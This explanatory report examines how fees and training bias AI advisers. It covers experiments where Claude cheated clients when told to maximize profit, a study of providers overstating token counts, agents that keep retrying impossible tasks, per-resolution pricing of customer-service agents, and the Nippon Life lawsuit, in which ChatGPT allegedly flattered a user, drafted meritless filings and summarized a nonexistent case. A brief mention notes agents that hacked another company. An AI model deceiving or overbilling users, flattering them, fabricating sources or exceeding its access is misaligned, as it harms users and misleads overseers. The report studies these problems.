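| Liability | 4 / 8 | Gave the right treatment and always charged for the major one | 2 | 5 |

With no rules, for example, the client pays 5 for a 50% chance of gaining 10, so on average she gains nothing and would do better to stay away. Visiting the AI expert was worthwhile only under liability, and even then Claude kept most of the benefit. With no rules, about 44% of people visited the AI expert, compared with 66% when the experts were human. They were right to be more cautious with the AI, since only about 30% of the human experts planned to cheat any client, although they had the same opportunity.

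In another version, Claude first saw records of 300 earlier choices by human clients. Under verifiability it charged 4 and 8, which gave it a profit of 2 on either treatment. According to the theory in the first section, equal profits should remove the temptation to choose the wrong treatment. Human clients seem to have trusted these prices, since 67% visited. But Claude still gave all of them the minor treatment, which cut their average gain from 4 to 1 and earned Claude nothing extra. It may have been following a crude rule that cheaper treatment means more profit. If so, equalizing the fees would not make an AI adviser honest, as it should make a mechanic, at least while the AI is instructed to maximize profit.

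Changing the objective helped, but the effect depended on the wording. In games where AI models played both sides, Erlei told some experts to maximize the total earnings of expert and client. These experts treated clients honestly under verifiability but overcharged 92% of the time under liability, because overcharging moves money from the client to the expert without changing the total. Experts told to care about fairness charged the honest price in 98% of cases.

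Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to Claude, and most did. In half of the games, the experts could also choose Claude's objective. Most often they had it maximize either their own earnings or total earnings, while about 20% chose fairness. When there were no rules, 66% of clients visited an expert if they couldn't see the objective, and 80% did if they could. Once clients could see it, the share of experts who had Claude maximize their own earnings fell from 53% to 11%, and the market's total earnings rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum possible.

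Disclosure worked much better in this game than among human advisers, who sometimes gave worse advice after disclosing a commission. One reason is that a client who saw a selfish objective could go to another expert, whereas the people guessing the value of coins had only one adviser. Another is that the disclosure was certain to be true, because the stated objective was the one that controlled Claude's decisions. A real company could announce that its assistant puts users first while training or instructing it to do something else.

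Experts also couldn't respond strategically, because they didn't know that clients might see the objective they chose for the AI. Their earnings suggest that some would have preferred to hide it. With no rules, experts earned most, 1.9 on average, when the AI was selfish and clients couldn't tell. They earned 1.5 when they could choose the objective and clients could see it. An honest company might gain from disclosure if its rivals had to disclose too, but if disclosure were voluntary, companies could still hide a selfish objective, the most profitable form of dishonesty.

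The game provides little evidence about advice to stop. Treating a large problem creates a net benefit of 4 and treating a small one creates 8, both more than the 1.6 from staying away, so an honest expert would never have a reason to turn a client away. Experts also had no way to recommend staying away. Like most of the Indian insurance visits, the game measures whether an adviser, here an AI, cheats a client who should go ahead.

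### From sponsors to the provider's own revenue

In all of these experiments, the conflict came from the model's instructions, which either named sponsors to promote or set out payoffs to pursue. Even the AI experts that Erlei gave no objective were prompted to plan a strategy for a game in which their role earned money. The results are therefore good evidence that a business can bias an assistant by instructing it. They apply most directly to shopping and booking assistants run by companies that earn commission.

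None of the three studies shows that a provider's own revenue biases a model that hasn't been told to promote anything. They didn't test whether a model recommends its maker's products over a rival's, or whether it advises more work when the provider charges by the token. A model that readily promotes an airline on request might still give impartial advice without such a request. Wu and colleagues also point out that they used only prompts, while a company could train a model to favor sponsors.

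Newer models have replaced most of the four leading models in the table, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older still. Their successors may be more or less honest. Wu and colleagues found that larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Since the difference between companies was so large, it probably depends on training choices that each company could change in its next model.

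A tester could look for bias from a provider's own revenue by comparing two versions of one model, one trained with a commercial signal such as subscription renewals and one without. Outsiders usually can't run this test. They could compare the provider's model with a rival's on the same question, but that would be less informative because the two models would differ in many other ways.

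## AI agents billed by the token or by the result

Even without a sponsor, a provider can profit from an AI assistant's advice by charging for the work. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, running searches or programs as they go. When an agent fails, its user has to decide whether to pay for another attempt, and often relies on the agent's explanation of what went wrong.

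The leading providers publish usage-based prices for their models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, a fifth less than the previous version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a model released in September 2026 at $10 and $50, plus fees when the model uses certain tools. At Anthropic's rates, an agent run that writes half a million tokens costs $20, plus the cost of the tokens it reads.

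The bill can depend more on which model is used than on the number of attempts. OpenAI's token rates for ChatGPT are five times as high for Astra as for GPT-6 Sol, the next model down. Advice to try again with the stronger model can therefore add much more to the bill than advice to try again with the same one.

Subscriptions cover the same models. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in several plans, and some ChatGPT plans include Astra up to a weekly or monthly cap on messages, according to the computing company Yotta Labs (2026). Below the cap, the plan works like a flat fee. But a subscriber who keeps reaching the cap might buy a larger plan, which would restore some of the provider's reward for prolonging a project.

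Companies that build products on these models often charge in units other than tokens. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that uses one credit per chat, at $299 a month for 500 credits, or about 60 cents each. Intercom, a rival, charges $0.99 for each case its agent resolves. OpenAI still charges for Astra by the token, but according to CloudZero, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should judge the price per completed task.

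### When another attempt is worth paying for

Suppose a business has a programming task worth $300 if an agent completes it. The first run has a 20% chance of success, and the chance halves after each failure, because the agent tries its most promising ideas first. Each run costs the provider $12. The table shows what each run adds on average if all earlier runs have failed.

| Run | Chance of success | Gain to buyer and provider together | Buyer's gain at $20 a run | Provider's gain at $20 a run | Provider's gain at $90 per success |
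|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $48 | $40 | $8 | $6 |
| 2 | 10% | $18 | $10 | $8 | −$3 |
| 3 | 5% | $3 | −$5 | $8 | −$7.50 |
| 4 | 2.5% | −$4.50 | −$12.50 | $8 | −$9.75 |

A third run costs $12 and has a 5% chance of producing $300, so it is worth $15. A fourth is worth only $7.50, so the buyer and the provider together do best to allow three runs.

At $20 a run, the buyer should stop after two runs. The provider earns $8 from each further run, however unlikely it is to succeed. If the provider's agent talks the buyer into a fourth run, the buyer loses $12.50 on average. The third run is less clear-cut, like some trials in the lawsuit example, because it costs the buyer more than it is worth to her but still increases the combined gain of buyer and provider. At any price between $12 and $15, the buyer would stop after three runs, which maximizes that combined gain.

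At $90 per success, the provider expects $18 from the first run, which covers its cost. It expects only $9 from a second run, which doesn't, so it stops after one. The buyer pays nothing for failures, so they would like the agent to keep trying indefinitely. One run has a 20% chance of completing the task, compared with almost 32% for three. An agent that favored its provider would now have a reason to call the task impossible. A higher price would help, but the provider wouldn't attempt a third run for less than $240 per success, which leaves the buyer only $60 of the $300.

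Polinsky and Rubinfeld proposed that lawyers bear the same share of the costs as they receive of the award, and their proposal also works here. The provider would receive 30% of the value of a success, or $90, and bear 30% of the $12 cost of each run. The buyer would pay the other $8.40 per run. Both would then gain from a third run and lose from a fourth.

All of this assumes that both sides know the odds, but the agent has read the error messages and the buyer often hasn't. If the agent put the third run's chance of success at 15% instead of 5%, the run would seem worth $45, and the buyer would pay $20 for it. Sharing the costs also requires the buyer to trust the provider's account of how much work each run took.

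### False bills, unneeded work and biased advice

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a provider could profit by overstating its token counts, and how to prevent this. The researchers presented it in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

A model might generate "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The user would see the same word and pay twice as much for it. Reporting extra tokens raises the provider's revenue but not its costs, which depend on the tokens the model actually generated.

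One safeguard would be to make providers reveal how likely the model was to choose each token. Many providers have their models choose only among the more likely tokens, so an odd way of splitting a word would look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest split. The researchers wrote a program that splits some of the tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't.

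In tests on answers to 600 real user prompts, the program could overcharge by up to 11.2% when a small Llama model chose among tokens that covered 99% of the probability. The maximum overcharge fell to 1.8% at 95% coverage and 0.28% at 90%. On a $20 bill, these maximums range from $2.24 down to about 6 cents. In many of the cases tested, the program earned more than it cost to run. However, it worked at a setting that makes the model's word choice unusually varied, which some users want for creative writing. The results show what a provider could do and are not evidence that any provider does it.

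Charging by the character would remove the provider's incentive to misreport how a text was split into tokens. If two ways of splitting the same text earned different amounts, the provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one, so the price must depend only on the text. The provider could also report any text as single characters, so the text's price must equal the sum of its characters' prices. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest setting the price per character to keep the provider's average profit margin the same. In their tests with the small Llama model, 92% to 94% of answers remained profitable. Those that lost money had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do.

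As the researchers acknowledge, a price per character doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier. Nor would it change what the model recommends. In the example with the $300 task, charging $22 for a $20 run is false billing, which an accurate token count would expose. If the agent really does run an extra $2 worth of pointless checks, the count is correct. Telling the buyer that a third run has a 15% chance of success is biased advice if the fee is the reason for it, and an accurate bill for that run wouldn't reveal the bias.

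### Agents that don't give up

Many agents persist with tasks they can't complete. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took tasks that several models had completed and removed the tools that every successful run had used. A task that involved a payment, for example, might lose the payment tool. Nine models then had to judge, before starting, whether each task was still possible. GPT-5.5 did best but wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst model did so with 73.9%. In one of the paper's examples, going ahead and failing cost more than ten times as much as stopping early. Human reviewers confirmed that about 94% of a sample of the tasks were impossible, so a few of these apparent mistakes were probably correct decisions.

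Agents also continue after they have enough evidence that they are stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software to repair and put obstacles in their way. Only outside help could remove some of these obstacles, such as a lack of permission to change the files. The agents had enough evidence of this after 7.5 steps on average but then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs used the whole budget of 80 steps.

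Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions on when to use it. That cut the further calls to 17.5 and the share of runs that exhausted the budget to 6.7%. It also led a few agents to give up too soon. When a fault would have cleared after two failed attempts, ten runs ended in a handover with no work done, nine of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In their handovers, agents almost always named the obstacle, but in 36% of cases they didn't fully explain what they had already done or checked, which the next person would need to know before deciding whether to continue.

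Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards completed tasks. Token pricing alone can't explain it, because OpenAI and Anthropic both charge by the token but their models behaved differently. OpenAI's two models never used up the budget on these obstacles, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in at least 64% of runs without the handover tool. Still, a provider that charges by the token loses some revenue when it corrects this behavior, whereas one that sells subscriptions saves money. It isn't known whether this affects how hard providers try to correct it.

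The agents seem to have more trouble acting on bad news than recognizing it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents research questions with a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. The models called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time when asked about them individually. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers made it answer all 284, it got 114 right.

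Some agents kept searching even when their own forecasts favored stopping. One Llama model answered at only 32 of the 595 points where it rated answering immediately as the better choice. This resembles the lawyer who gives an honest forecast and then recommends something else, although the model was not paid.

Stating a limit in the prompt didn't help the smaller models much. When they knew they had eight actions, they usually waited for the last one before answering. With sixteen, they waited for the sixteenth, which roughly doubled their calls to a failing search tool without improving their answers. A provider that charged for each call would have sold twice as much for nothing. They also waited for the deadline when the prompt gave a price for each call. (A stopping rule that the surrounding software enforced worked better.)

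### Whether past spending sways a model

A sunk cost is money or effort that no later decision can recover. In the example above, the $40 that the buyer has spent on two failed runs shouldn't count in favor of a third. The failures should count against it, because they lower the odds that a third run will succeed. People often put more into a failing project because of what they have already spent, especially if they chose the project themselves.

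*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, a classic test of whether decision-makers put more money into a failing choice when it was their own. The model had to divide $20 million between two divisions of a company. When the division it had chosen earlier had done badly, it gave that division $4.65 million on average, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the choice.

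Barkett and colleagues also tested the model as an adviser to an executive who wanted to put more money into a failing division. It supported the plan in none of 500 trials. But it also supported reinvesting in only 5.6% of trials when the division had done well, so it may have rejected the plan for reasons that had little to do with the division's results. The rejections are therefore not clear evidence of candid advice to stop.

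The model's decisions varied widely with the circumstances. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of cases. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for decades and whose stock options depended on it. On average, it gave the division 69% of the budget. The stock options are the closest thing to a fee in any of these persistence experiments, but the prompt also mentioned a divorce, a threatened job and a child's college tuition, so there is no way to tell how much the options contributed.

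In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, whether or not the prompt named the effect. Bose also cites research by Pagliaro in which eight models showed weak or negligible effects.

These tests used short written cases, and agents in the middle of a task behave somewhat differently. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models a record of ten searches that had followed a false trail, then let them continue. For comparison, they also gave the models an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Eight of the nine models were less likely to find the right trail after the false one. For seven of them, the difference was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and they still changed course most of the time. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, changed course in 87% of cases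 after irrelevant searches but only 23.5% after the false trail.

Describing the wasted work in the prompt as the model's own rather than somebody else's made no detectable difference. A person who keeps going to avoid admitting a mistake would probably act differently if the mistake were somebody else's. The models may simply have been continuing the pattern in the prompt, in which case a fresh conversation without the record of that work might produce better advice.

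A test case in *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, comes closer to a real go or no-go decision. A company has spent $5 million on a customer loyalty platform that is 90% complete. Finishing it would cost another $950,000, but the market has collapsed. The recommended answer is to stop. According to *KWBench*, models default to "finish and test", but this comes from its description of the trap in the test case and isn't a measured rate.

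Models generally seem better at disregarding sunk costs in a written case than at abandoning their own failing work. A user who asks an agent whether to stop may therefore get better advice than the agent's behavior would suggest. These experiments measured persistence without varying what the provider earned, so they can't show whether fees bias an agent's advice.

### Customer-service agents paid per resolved case

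Intercom sells Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses. Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for anything more. According to its price list, Intercom charges even when a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves. It doesn't charge when the customer asks for a human.

Suppose Fin handles 100 chats and solves the customer's problem in 60 of them. Another 15 customers get an answer that doesn't help and abandon the chat, and 25 ask for a human and are transferred to one. Intercom would bill for 75 chats, a total of $74.25, or about $1.24 for each problem Fin solved.

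Intercom earns as much from the 15 customers who gave up as from 15 satisfied ones. If Fin had told them it couldn't help and they had asked for a human, Intercom would have earned $14.85 less. If Fin had persuaded five of the other 25 to settle for its answer, Intercom would have earned $4.95 more. Intercom also has a financial incentive for Fin to give a doubtful answer rather than ask a clarifying question, because Intercom doesn't charge if the customer leaves after a question.

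In the $300 task example, payment by result rewarded the provider for giving up early. Here Intercom also gets paid when the customer gives up, because of how a result is defined. The company can see that a customer has left but not whether the problem is solved.

Customers who get advice from Fin have no say in its price, and the business that pays for it may not object when they quietly give up. Handing a customer over to an employee takes staff time that probably costs more than Fin's 99-cent fee, so the business can save money when the customer gives up instead, at least until that customer goes to a competitor.

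Intercom's rules offer some protection. By default, Fin hands over without charge when it detects frustration, and businesses can add their own rules for free handovers. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

Intercom does charge for planned handovers. It bills $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that a business has set up to end with a human taking over. If all 25 handovers in the example had been of this kind, Intercom would have billed for all 100 chats. Intercom says it introduced the charge because some businesses wanted Fin to do part of the work on cases such as transaction disputes, where their policies required a human. Since a planned handover earns Intercom as much as a resolution, the company has much less reason to avoid one. It still earns nothing from unplanned handovers, where Fin turns out to be unable to help.

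With a flat price per chat, like eesel's, the provider would earn the same whether the agent answered the question or handed the chat to a person. But the provider would also earn the full price if the agent immediately handed over every difficult case.

Intercom's prices for sales are closer to a fee for advice on whether to proceed. Fin can assess whether a potential buyer is worth a salesperson's time. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin qualifies the person for a sales call and $0.99 when Fin rejects them, so Intercom earns $9 more for a yes. However, the business using Fin sets the criteria, and its sales staff would probably notice if many of the leads were hopeless.

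The price list shows what Intercom would gain, but not whether that incentive affects Fin's behavior. Buyers also have trouble keeping track of the billing rules. When bosbeest complained on Intercom's forum in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the company admitted that it had misdescribed its billing at an event. It had told the audience that it wouldn't charge if an employee replied after Fin's answer, when in fact it could.

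### What could keep the bias in check

The provider's $8 gain from another run disappears if other customers are waiting to pay $20 for the same capacity, just as an hourly lawyer's gain from a trial disappears if other clients would fill the same hours. Providers cap subscribers' messages, which suggests that they often want people to use less, although a provider with spare capacity might still set caps to control costs.

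Competition also helps where buyers can compare the cost of finished work. OpenAI advertises that it trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries. A company that sells tokens would have little reason to advertise this unless buyers cared about the total bill. But competition can make false billing worse. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could charge less per token than an honest one and make up the difference by overstating its token counts. If its price per token were 20% lower and its reported count 25% higher, it would earn the same from each answer and attract more customers.

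Falling prices reduce the harm that one bad recommendation can do. If the price of a run in the example fell from $20 to $5, and the cost of supplying it from $12 to $3, the buyer should allow four runs instead of two. A fifth would cost her only $1.25 more than it was worth. Advice to keep trying would also be right more often. The benefit could disappear if agents used the cheaper tokens to take many more steps.

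Buyers who measure results are probably the strongest check. In January 2025, one business reported in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, another thread on Intercom's forum, that close to 30% of its cases were confirmed resolutions, and it considered "assumed resolution" a misnomer. A company that gave an agent 1,000 tasks like the one in the example, and allowed three runs, would see about 720 third attempts and 36 successes, a rate of 5%. It could then ignore an agent's claim that a third attempt had a 15% chance. Someone with a single failing project has no such record, just as a client with a single lawsuit has none.

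## ChatGPT and the lawsuit that was already settled

Graciela Dela Torre, a disability claimant in Illinois, asked ChatGPT about her only lawsuit almost a year after it had ended. Her case led to one of the first lawsuits accusing a major AI company of practicing law without a license.

Most of the story comes from one side, Nippon Life (2026), the American insurer that Dela Torre had sued. The company told it in a complaint against OpenAI, filed in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. Dela Torre's filings and the judge's orders are public, but her conversations with ChatGPT are not, and the complaint describes the most important one without quoting it.

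### From the settlement to a second lawsuit

The insurer covered employees of Nippon Express USA, where Dela Torre worked. It began paying her disability benefits in 2019 and stopped in November 2021, after deciding that she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued a year later. In January 2024 the insurer paid her to settle, and she signed a release giving up all further claims connected with the policy. On January 24 the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which normally bars another suit over the same claim.

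On January 3, 2025, she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement was based on errors and missing documents and she wanted to challenge it. Four days later he denied the errors, reminded her of the release and told her the case could not be reopened.

He was right to tell her to stop, as it turned out, but she had some reason to want a second opinion. She was accusing him of mistakes, so he was judging his own work, and agreeing with her might have exposed him to a claim. His answer was also slightly too absolute. Rule 60(b) of the federal court rules lets a judge undo a final judgment on a few grounds, including fraud and newly discovered evidence, if the request comes within a year. A fully candid lawyer might have told her that she could try but would almost certainly lose.

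Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that his letter dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility for her dissatisfaction. She then fired her lawyers.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) describes this as ChatGPT telling her that her attorney's advice was wrong, which goes slightly further than the complaint does. She had asked about her lawyer's motives, but her chances depended on the release. ChatGPT could have been right that the lawyer's letter was defensive without that affecting her case. It would have been more useful if it had told her that the lawyer had an interest in defending his work but was probably right about the release, and that another lawyer could check.

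Instead, according to the complaint, ChatGPT helped her by proposing arguments under Rule 60(b) that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only afterward. She entered the case representing herself on January 22, two days before the one-year limit expired. On February 13 the judge upheld the settlement and refused to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

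By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added the insurer to that lawsuit. Nippon Life counts 30 motions, notices and other papers that she filed in the first case after asking to reopen it. In the second, it lists 44 motions and similar requests, plus 14 requests for the judge to accept a fact without proof. One document appears in both lists, so the total is 87. In one filing, she demanded medical proof that the insurer's lawyer, who had been in an accident, was really injured. In another, she cited a decision that, according to the insurer, does not exist. When asked about this decision, ChatGPT produced a summary of it.

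There is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT drafted these papers. They share its formatting, including the small icons beside the headings, and Dela Torre described ChatGPT in a filing as a tool for people like her. It is much less clear whose idea each paper was, because she had wanted to challenge the settlement before she opened the chat.

Lawyers' fees would probably have stopped her sooner. Contingency lawyers screen out cases like this one, and a lawyer charging $300 an hour and spending two hours on each of 87 documents would have billed $52,200. ChatGPT charged her nothing extra for another motion, but the insurer had to pay lawyers to respond and puts its costs at about $300,000.

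### OpenAI's defence

The insurer accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break her contract, helping her abuse the court's procedures, and practicing law in Illinois without a license. It wants its $300,000 back, another $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that OpenAI stop practicing law in the state.

OpenAI first said that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. In May 2026 the company asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its main argument, RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports, was that ChatGPT isn't a person and doesn't possess or apply any legal expertise. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. It was for the judge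 in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were proper.

That last point has some merit. The judge did decide, about three weeks after she entered the case, and courts have ways to restrain people who file too much. But that doesn't help the insurer with the costs it had already run up.

Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, objects that OpenAI is being inconsistent, since it also told the court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice". The two positions seem more compatible than Kalish allows. A law book also helps people who have no lawyer, and nobody thinks a book intends anything. The comparison breaks down elsewhere, because a book can't read a letter from the reader's lawyer and call it manipulative.

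In its reply, the insurer focused on OpenAI rather than ChatGPT. It argued that a company is responsible for its tools, that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. The insurer also cited OpenAI's report that its agents had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which is hard to reconcile with calling ChatGPT a predictor of likely words. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that what matters is whether the AI desired the outcome.

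Sources also disagree about when OpenAI banned using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. The insurer dates the ban to October 29, 2025, after most of the events. Stanford Law School dates a similar change to October 2024, before Dela Torre's first question. If the earlier date is right, ChatGPT drafted the motion when OpenAI already had a rule against this use.

The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on October 9, 2026. The February 2025 ruling established only that Dela Torre's agreement was valid and that her first lawsuit would stay closed.

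A verdict might not reveal much about candid advice anyway. OpenAI could win even if the advice was terrible, because software can't intend to break a contract. It could also lose the licensing claim over excellent advice, because unlicensed advice is illegal regardless of its quality.

### Whether ChatGPT is built to keep users talking

Nippon Life also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged so that it could collect their conversations and train new models on them. ChatGPT supposedly encouraged Dela Torre to break the settlement because a legal fight would keep her using it. If so, this would be fee bias in which the provider gains data instead of money.

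The insurer makes the allegation "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for something a party suspects and hopes to prove later, and cites no document, witness or experiment to support it. The reasoning also has a gap, because a product can be designed to hold people's attention without being designed to send them to court. ChatGPT could have kept Dela Torre just as busy by helping her complain about her lawyer or look for other benefits.

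The provider doesn't obviously have a financial incentive to prolong conversations either. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and each exchange about a legal document costs the provider 5 cents. The provider keeps $15 if she has 100 exchanges in a month, but loses $5 if a lawsuit raises that to 500. The extra 400 exchanges cost $20, so they would have to be worth that much to the provider in some other way.

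It seems doubtful that training data would be worth that much in this case, because a model would presumably learn little from the fiftieth motion in one dispute that it had not learned from the first few. Renewals are a more plausible source of gain. If the lawsuit led her to keep her subscription two months longer than she otherwise would have, and she used it lightly in those months, the provider would gain $30 and come out ahead. But a single agreeable answer might win the same renewal at less cost.

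The complaint doesn't state whether Dela Torre paid for ChatGPT. If she used the free version, each answer cost OpenAI money and brought in no immediate revenue, because ChatGPT carried no ads until 2026. OpenAI might still have hoped she would subscribe. Now that free users see ads, a longer conversation can earn money directly, so the engagement motive is more plausible than it was in January 2025.

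OpenAI's internal records would be the best evidence. They could show whether the company rewarded models in training for longer conversations or more return visits, and whether it ever released a version because people used it more, despite signs that its advice was worse. If OpenAI did reward engagement, comparing versions of a model trained with and without a commercial signal, as suggested earlier, could test the effect on advice. To support the insurer's account, the version trained for engagement would have to recommend continuing more often in hopeless cases, not just give longer answers.

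The full chat logs would help clarify Dela Torre's own case. ChatGPT may have suggested the next motion unprompted, or it may have warned her that she would probably lose and then drafted what she asked for. The complaint is consistent with both. If the case survives OpenAI's motion to dismiss, the insurer can try to obtain the logs and the training records.

OpenAI's own publications partly support the theory. As the first section described, the company used thumbs-up ratings to train an update that turned out sycophantic, and it looks at usage patterns when it tests candidate models. So usage has had some influence on which models people get. But the sycophantic update came out in April 2025, three months after the question about gaslighting, so it can't explain the answer she received.

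Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* cites a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which reported in July 2026 that chatbots had become sycophantic because people prefer responses that agree with them. The panel added that chatbots do this "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment". Experiments support the claim about what people prefer, but the claim about purpose is an inference, the same one the insurer makes.

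### How users' approval could have the same effect

The main experiments are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models questions in which people described something they had done or planned to do, and compared the answers with human ones. The models affirmed the users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when other readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side about half the time.

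The researchers then tested how agreeable answers affect people. Some participants imagined themselves in a conflict, and others discussed one from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got agreeable answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

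These were personal disputes, not decisions about lawsuits or investments. Still, Dela Torre's question was about a quarrel with her lawyer, and her reported behavior resembles that of the participants. She came away surer of her own side and ended the relationship. (The experiments measured what people said they would do, mostly after one conversation, so they can't show that a chatbot would lead anybody to file 87 documents.)

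The preference for agreeable answers is the more important finding for candid advice because it supports the first section's suggestion that a provider could end up with a sycophantic model just by training on what users like.

Such a model would favor whatever the user hoped to hear, whether that was to continue or to stop. But people who ask whether to continue have often already put a lot in and would like to be told that it can still work. Suppose 200 people ask about their lawsuits, half of which are strong and half weak, and 80% of each group hope to continue. An honest assistant advises people with strong cases to continue and people with weak cases to stop. An agreeable one does the same, except that when the user hopes for the wrong answer, it gives that answer half the time.

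| Cases | Hoping to continue | Hoping to stop | Told to continue by the honest assistant | Told to continue by the agreeable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong | 80 | 20 | 100 | 90 |
| 100 weak | 80 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

The agreeable assistant tells 130 people to continue instead of 100. Forty people with weak cases go ahead, and ten with strong cases give up. An observer who saw only the totals might suspect that the provider was paid for prolonging lawsuits. If most of the 200 had been tired of their lawsuits, the same assistant would have seemed biased toward stopping.

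Whether this counts as fee bias depends partly on the definition. A charity that trained its model on the same ratings would get the same flattery, and the fee wouldn't be the cause. If a company noticed the flattery and kept it because subscribers liked it, the fee would be part of the cause. The advice would look the same from outside in both cases, which is another reason the insurer needs OpenAI's internal records.

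Stanford Law School treats sycophancy as central to Dela Torre's case. It describes four stages leading to a lawsuit. The assistant explains the law using the user's facts, applies it to her situation, shifts its assessment toward the conclusion she wants, and then recommends action or drafts a document. On this account, the third stage turns an explanation into a court filing, and it happens over many agreeable replies.

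This is a plausible reading, but the complaint doesn't establish the third stage. *Designed to Agree* notes that agreeing with a user isn't sycophancy if the user is right. Somebody would have to give ChatGPT the same letter with a neutral question to know whether her wording changed the answer. (A later section describes such a test.) ChatGPT might have called the letter manipulative no matter who asked, which would be a different kind of bad judgment.

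Companies have replaced most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, as well as the one that answered Dela Torre, so the 49% figure shouldn't be applied to current assistants. The commercial pressure behind that figure has probably changed less, because companies still compete for users who like being agreed with.

### More people in court without lawyers

One lawsuit can't show how often this happens. Court statistics cover far more people but give much less detail about what each person was told.

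Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, leaving out prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. The share of cases with self-represented litigants stayed at about 11% for about two decades, but was 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

The increase was concentrated in cases that mostly require a well-organized account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints, consumer credit disputes and foreclosures. There was essentially no increase in patent and securities fraud cases, which need long expert work. This is roughly what we would expect if chatbots were making complaints easier to write.

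Shah and Levy also ran a program that detects AI-generated text on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. It flagged only one of the 800 filed before chatbots arrived, so false alarms seem rare. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Kalish mentions a second study with a similar result and describes both figures as shares of self-represented litigants' filings.

If that description is right, AI-written complaints were about 3% of all cases (18% of 16.8%). The self-represented share rose by almost 6 percentage points, so even if nobody would have filed those complaints without AI, they would account for only about half of the increase. The rest could come from people who took a chatbot's advice but wrote the complaint themselves, or who edited its draft enough to escape detection. It could also have nothing to do with AI.

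Everyone gained access to each chatbot at the same moment, so the researchers had no courts or people without AI to use as a comparison, unlike in North Carolina, where some counties kept hourly fees. They claim only that the timing is hard to explain unless AI played some part. That is fairly persuasive, because the figure had long been stable before 2022 and had not moved much even during the Great Recession or a surge in immigration cases.

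Self-represented cases also became busier. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearings) per court from the first 180 days of these cases was 158% above its average before AI. Part of the increase came from there being more cases. If the number of cases with lawyers stayed constant, the rise in the self-represented share from 11% to 16.8% means about 63% more self-represented cases, and entries per case would have to rise by nearly 60% to account for the rest. This estimate is rough because the docket data don't cover every court. Nor did each litigant necessarily file 60% more, since one motion can produce a response from the other side and an order from the judge.

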